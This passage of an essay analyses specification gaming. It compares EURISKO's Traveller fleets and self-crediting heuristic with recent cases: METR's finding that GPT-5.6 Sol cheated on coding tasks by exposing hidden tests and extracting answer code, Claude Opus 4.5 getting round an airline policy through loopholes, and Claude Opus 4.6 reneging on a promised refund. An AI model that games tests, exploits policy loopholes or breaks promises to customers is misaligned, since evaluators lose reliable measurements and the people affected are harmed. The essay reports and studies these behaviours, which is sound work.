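The list's entry on EURISKO credits Lenat's 1983 work but gives the title and address of Johnson's 1984 article, which contradicts the entry. Johnson describes ships that were slow and clumsy because of their heavy armour, and writes that EURISKO had judged defence more important than offence. The entry's wording is much closer to the "defenseless and immobile ships" of Gladwell's article. Anyone who learned about the case from the list would therefore have the wrong idea of the fleet, though not of how it won.

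A later and fuller edition survives in a third party's copy, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which may not match Krakovna's wording. The copy divides each case into an intended goal and a misspecified one. For the fleets, the misspecified goal is to win games in the competition, and the intended goal is to win them while playing within the "spirit of the game". Nothing Lenat wrote suggests that he intended to respect that spirit. The organisers may have wanted entrants to do so, but they did not set the program's goal.

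This makes the fleets unusual on the list. In most of the other cases, the people who wrote the objective also wanted the outcome. For example, the developers of a boat-racing program chose its reward and wanted it to finish the race, but it went in circles hitting the same targets for points. With the fleets, GDW wrote the rules and Lenat ran the program, and only GDW had a reason to be disappointed.

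The fleets arguably count as specification gaming because the rulebooks were a specification too. GDW wrote them to produce a certain kind of battle, and Lenat's fleet met every written requirement without producing that kind of battle. The search also works the same way whoever wrote the rules. It tries many designs and keeps those that score well, whether or not they serve any purpose the score leaves out.

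The argument against calling EURISKO's win gaming is that TCS was a contest, where players are expected to look for legal advantages. If an unforeseen legal win counts as gaming, so does any surprising new strategy in chess. The label would also cover the runner-up and every player who bought a single laser battery as padding. Johnson seems to have distinguished the fleets from the self-crediting heuristic, since he wrote that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat" but used no such word for the fleets.

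In designing the fleets, EURISKO exploited GDW's rules, not the objective Lenat had given it. I would therefore count the fleets as an example of what optimisers do to rules, but only a weak example of an AI system failing to do what its operator wants. The self-crediting heuristic, which came from the same program, is a much better example of that failure.

### Exploits from 2025 and 2026

Recent AI models also exploit loopholes, some in ways closer to EURISKO's fleets than others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR uses the results to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50%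 chance of completing.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

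| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

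The organisers at San Mateo would have faced a similar choice if they had tried to score wins that used loopholes. If they had counted such a win as a success, Lenat would have kept the title. If they had counted it as a failure, they would have disqualified him and probably the runner-up, and the title would have gone to someone who lost in an earlier round. Discarding those games would have left the tournament without a final.

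The main difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol used some strategies that the tasks disallowed, while Lenat's fleets were legal. Secretly reading the opponent's fleet list before the San Mateo tournament would have been a closer equivalent. But METR's definition also covers bugs and refers to "expected" constraints. If GDW's expectations had counted, the crew of 101 might have counted as cheating too.

An airline test of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a closer parallel to a win within the rules. The airline's written policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing, is quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* and describes two ways the model got round this. It could cancel the booking and make a new one, which the policy treated as different from a change. It could also upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin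 class, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight.

The model broke no written rule, but refusal was the correct answer on the test, so its score went down. EURISKO's designs, by contrast, survived because they won. Anthropic thought that apparent empathy for customers in difficulty drove the model's behaviour. It covers the behaviour in the system card under "policy loophole discovery", but in its launch announcement it praised the upgrade as an insightful and legitimate solution.

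In a third case, the operator gave an instruction as blunt as Lenat's. Experimenters told several models to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and finish with as much money as possible. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 made $5,478 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 made $3,591. Among other methods, Claude agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then backed out. If the experimenters wanted the largest balance by any means, the model did what they wanted. But a real owner who gave the same instruction would probably expect the business to keep its promises, so the same program could meet its stated objective without doing what its operator wanted.

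| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who was harmed | Who could patch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's fleets | GDW | Other entrants, and organisers who wanted a different kind of contest | GDW, between tournaments |
| The self-crediting heuristic | Lenat | Lenat, whose ratings became misleading | Lenat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's coding test | The designers of the tasks | Anyone who needed a reliable estimate | METR, by changing tasks, instructions or scoring |
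| Claude Opus 4.5's airline test | The authors of the test | A simulated airline | Whoever writes the airline's policy |
| Claude Opus 4.6's vending business | The experimenters | Simulated customers | The experimenters, by changing the instruction |

The harm in the TCS case was small and fairly shared, since every entrant had agreed to the same rules, could have used the same loopholes, and stood to lose only a game. A misleading test of an AI model can affect people who had no part in the test, if they rely on the result to decide whether the model is safe to use.

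Lenat thought that EURISKO found loopholes partly because it had no information about what a fleet was supposed to look like. Ignorance of what people want may help a program find loopholes, but recent models have exploited them without it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports an experiment in which all of the large or proprietary models identified what the user meant by ambiguous instructions. When deciding how many objects to give away, some of them, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, still gave only one, however large their budget was. Most of the others gave more as the budget grew.

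### What one patch can show

GDW changed the rules once and EURISKO won again, so one round of repairs was not enough to stop Lenat. This single case is very weak evidence of how often such repairs fail. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after one failure in one attempt the rate could still plausibly be between about 22% and 97% (a 90% interval).

Even that conclusion relies too heavily on the second tournament, which Lenat might have won through better preparation, without finding any new loopholes.

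What happened to individual loopholes is more informative. The ban on repairs worked, because it made the lifeboat almost useless. The drop-tank loophole apparently stayed open until the 1983 rules. At least one loophole was new. In the 1983 companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat wrote that the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated, though he gave no count. He also mentioned a ship that fired on itself and sank when damaged, to keep the fleet agile. The story of the self-sinking ship is therefore 26 years older than Gladwell's article, although the passage doesn't show that Lenat used the tactic in a tournament battle.

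Patches can easily create loopholes because rules interact. Suppose a game has 200 rules, which make 19,900 pairs. Changing 15 of them, the number of proposals in Housman's draft, affects 2,880 pairs. Someone writing a patch will check that it stops the known exploit, but is unlikely to check thousands of combinations by hand. At eight minutes per battle, one of Lenat's machines could have fought a battle for each affected pair in 16 days. One battle per pair would not find every loophole, but GDW had a year between tournaments and could have asked Lenat to run his program on the draft rules.

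EURISKO once helped with a repair of this kind by accident. Lenat had given it descriptions of EQ and EQUAL, two LISP functions that compare two things. EQ is the faster and stricter test. One of the program's heuristics led it to try EQ first inside EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise this made EQUAL faster. A small bug in that version of LISP had been slowing EQUAL down when the two things were identical. Unlike the flaws in the Traveller rules, the bug was found without anyone losing a tournament. Everyone involved wanted it gone, and it was fixed as soon as the cause was clear.

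The self-crediting heuristic was harder to fix. Heuristics could read and change all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. GDW never had this problem, since entrants could exploit the rulebook but could not rewrite it. Protecting rules from modification does not stop a program from exploiting a bad rule as written.

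Another approach is to state the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. According to the system card passage that thezvi quotes, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the airline loopholes when the policy explained that it was meant to prevent every route to a change, direct or indirect. Stating the purpose would not have worked on EURISKO, which could only follow conditions Lenat had coded, though it might have worked on Lenat if GDW had written that every fleet must be able to travel on after a battle, or had let a referee reject fleets that defeated the purpose of a rule. Players would then have argued about the referee's judgement instead of the wording. Since some models exploit instructions they understand, stating the purpose clearly may not always be enough.

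It can also be hard to tell whether a patch has worked. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but warned that a future model that showed much less misbehaviour might have learned to avoid detection. At the TCS tournaments, everyone could see the winning ships and look up the rules that allowed them.
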